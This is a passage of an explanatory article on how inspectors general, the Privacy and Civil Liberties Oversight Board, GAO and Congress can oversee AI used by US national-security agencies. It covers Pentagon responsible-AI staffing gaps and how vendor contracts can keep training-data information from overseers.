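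In the United States, inspectors general work inside the agencies and have broad rights to their records. The Justice Department inspector general's report on the DEA shows how much they can uncover. The Director of National Intelligence can block an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general if vital national security interests require it, but must then tell the congressional intelligence committees why. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

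The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent body within the executive branch, with access to classified information. Deeks suggests that Congress could model a new AI board on it, and Patel notes that it has already reported on facial recognition at airports. But the existing board would need a much larger budget and a wider remit to cover AI throughout national security. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with one member. It needs a quorum of three to open new investigations.

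The remaining overseers also have fewer written standards to apply. According to EPIC, the framework that accompanied NSM-25 banned some uses of AI, subjected high-impact uses to extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC says NSPM-11 contains nothing equivalent. An inspector general could have checked a model against each of those minimum practices. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the law protects many noncitizens too.

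The most detailed recent evidence comes from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which published *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* on October 14, 2026. The report covers the Pentagon, which includes the NSA and several other intelligence agencies. In February, the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI, including Maven, the project behind NATO's system. Its "responsible AI" policy is based on ethical principles from 2020 and six tenets from 2021, which cover matters such as testing and oversight.

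Few people are available to help apply the policy. The division responsible for it had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council where different parts of the Pentagon could discuss problems stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Each part of the Pentagon has to apply the policy to its own work, so the division isn't supposed to inspect all 378 projects itself. But it provides much of the guidance, and the officials GAO surveyed wanted more access to its expertise.

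GAO asked officials about ten selected projects out of 378. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with them. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to give reliable percentages, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because without it overseers may have no records to examine.

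The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a formal charter and to address the staff shortage, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganization. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out two older recommendations.

GAO would find it harder to examine the fuel-plant model. A 2011 intelligence directive, ICD 114, generally keeps the agency from obtaining information for reviews of core intelligence work, including analytical techniques. That leaves the review mainly to the intelligence committees and the inspectors general. The committees can demand almost any document, but they would need their own experts to assess a neural network.

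### When the vendor keeps the secret

The right to see an agency's records doesn't give an overseer information the agency never received. Suppose a company sells the agency the image model that produces the heat reading of 0.9. The agency can show an inspector its own three weights, the thermal image and the final score. But if the contract doesn't entitle the agency to know which pictures the company trained the model on, the inspector can't learn from the agency whether any of them showed glassworks.

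Patel recounts Deeks's warning that companies could be careless or untruthful about their training data, exaggerate how well their systems work, or refuse to share data and algorithms with the government. Government lawyers would then struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially when a contractor had trained it. The overseer might have no power to question the company directly. The British commissioner's power to demand information, for instance, covers officials and telecoms companies but may not cover a firm that only sold the agency software.

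The engineers who know most about the image model may also lack clearance to see the thermal image that it misread. The agency then can't share the failed case with them, and they can't give the agency the diagnosis it needs. A few company engineers with clearance could examine the case on the agency's premises, but they would be investigating their employer's product, so an independent expert should be able to check their conclusions.

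Some agencies may not know what to ask for in a contract. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some officials reported difficulty getting technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals, and agencies didn't regularly collect and share lessons from earlier purchases. An agency that accepts a weak contract may have no right to the information an inspector wants, and may not find this out until the inspector arrives.

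The best time for an agency to secure access is before it signs the contract, while the company still wants the sale. The agency could require a description of the training data, notice of each update, the right to run its own tests, and cleared engineers who can help after a failure. The contract should explicitly extend each right to inspectors general and other overseers. The Pentagon has shown that it will insist on terms it cares about. GAO notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon could use the same bargaining power to demand access for inspectors, though a company might charge more or decline to sell.

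Buying from several vendors, as NSPM-11 directs, would make it easier to turn down a company that refused, and would also give the inspectors more models to examine. Running a model on the agency's own computers would let an inspector test as many cases as she liked without alerting the company, but it wouldn't reveal how the company had trained the model.
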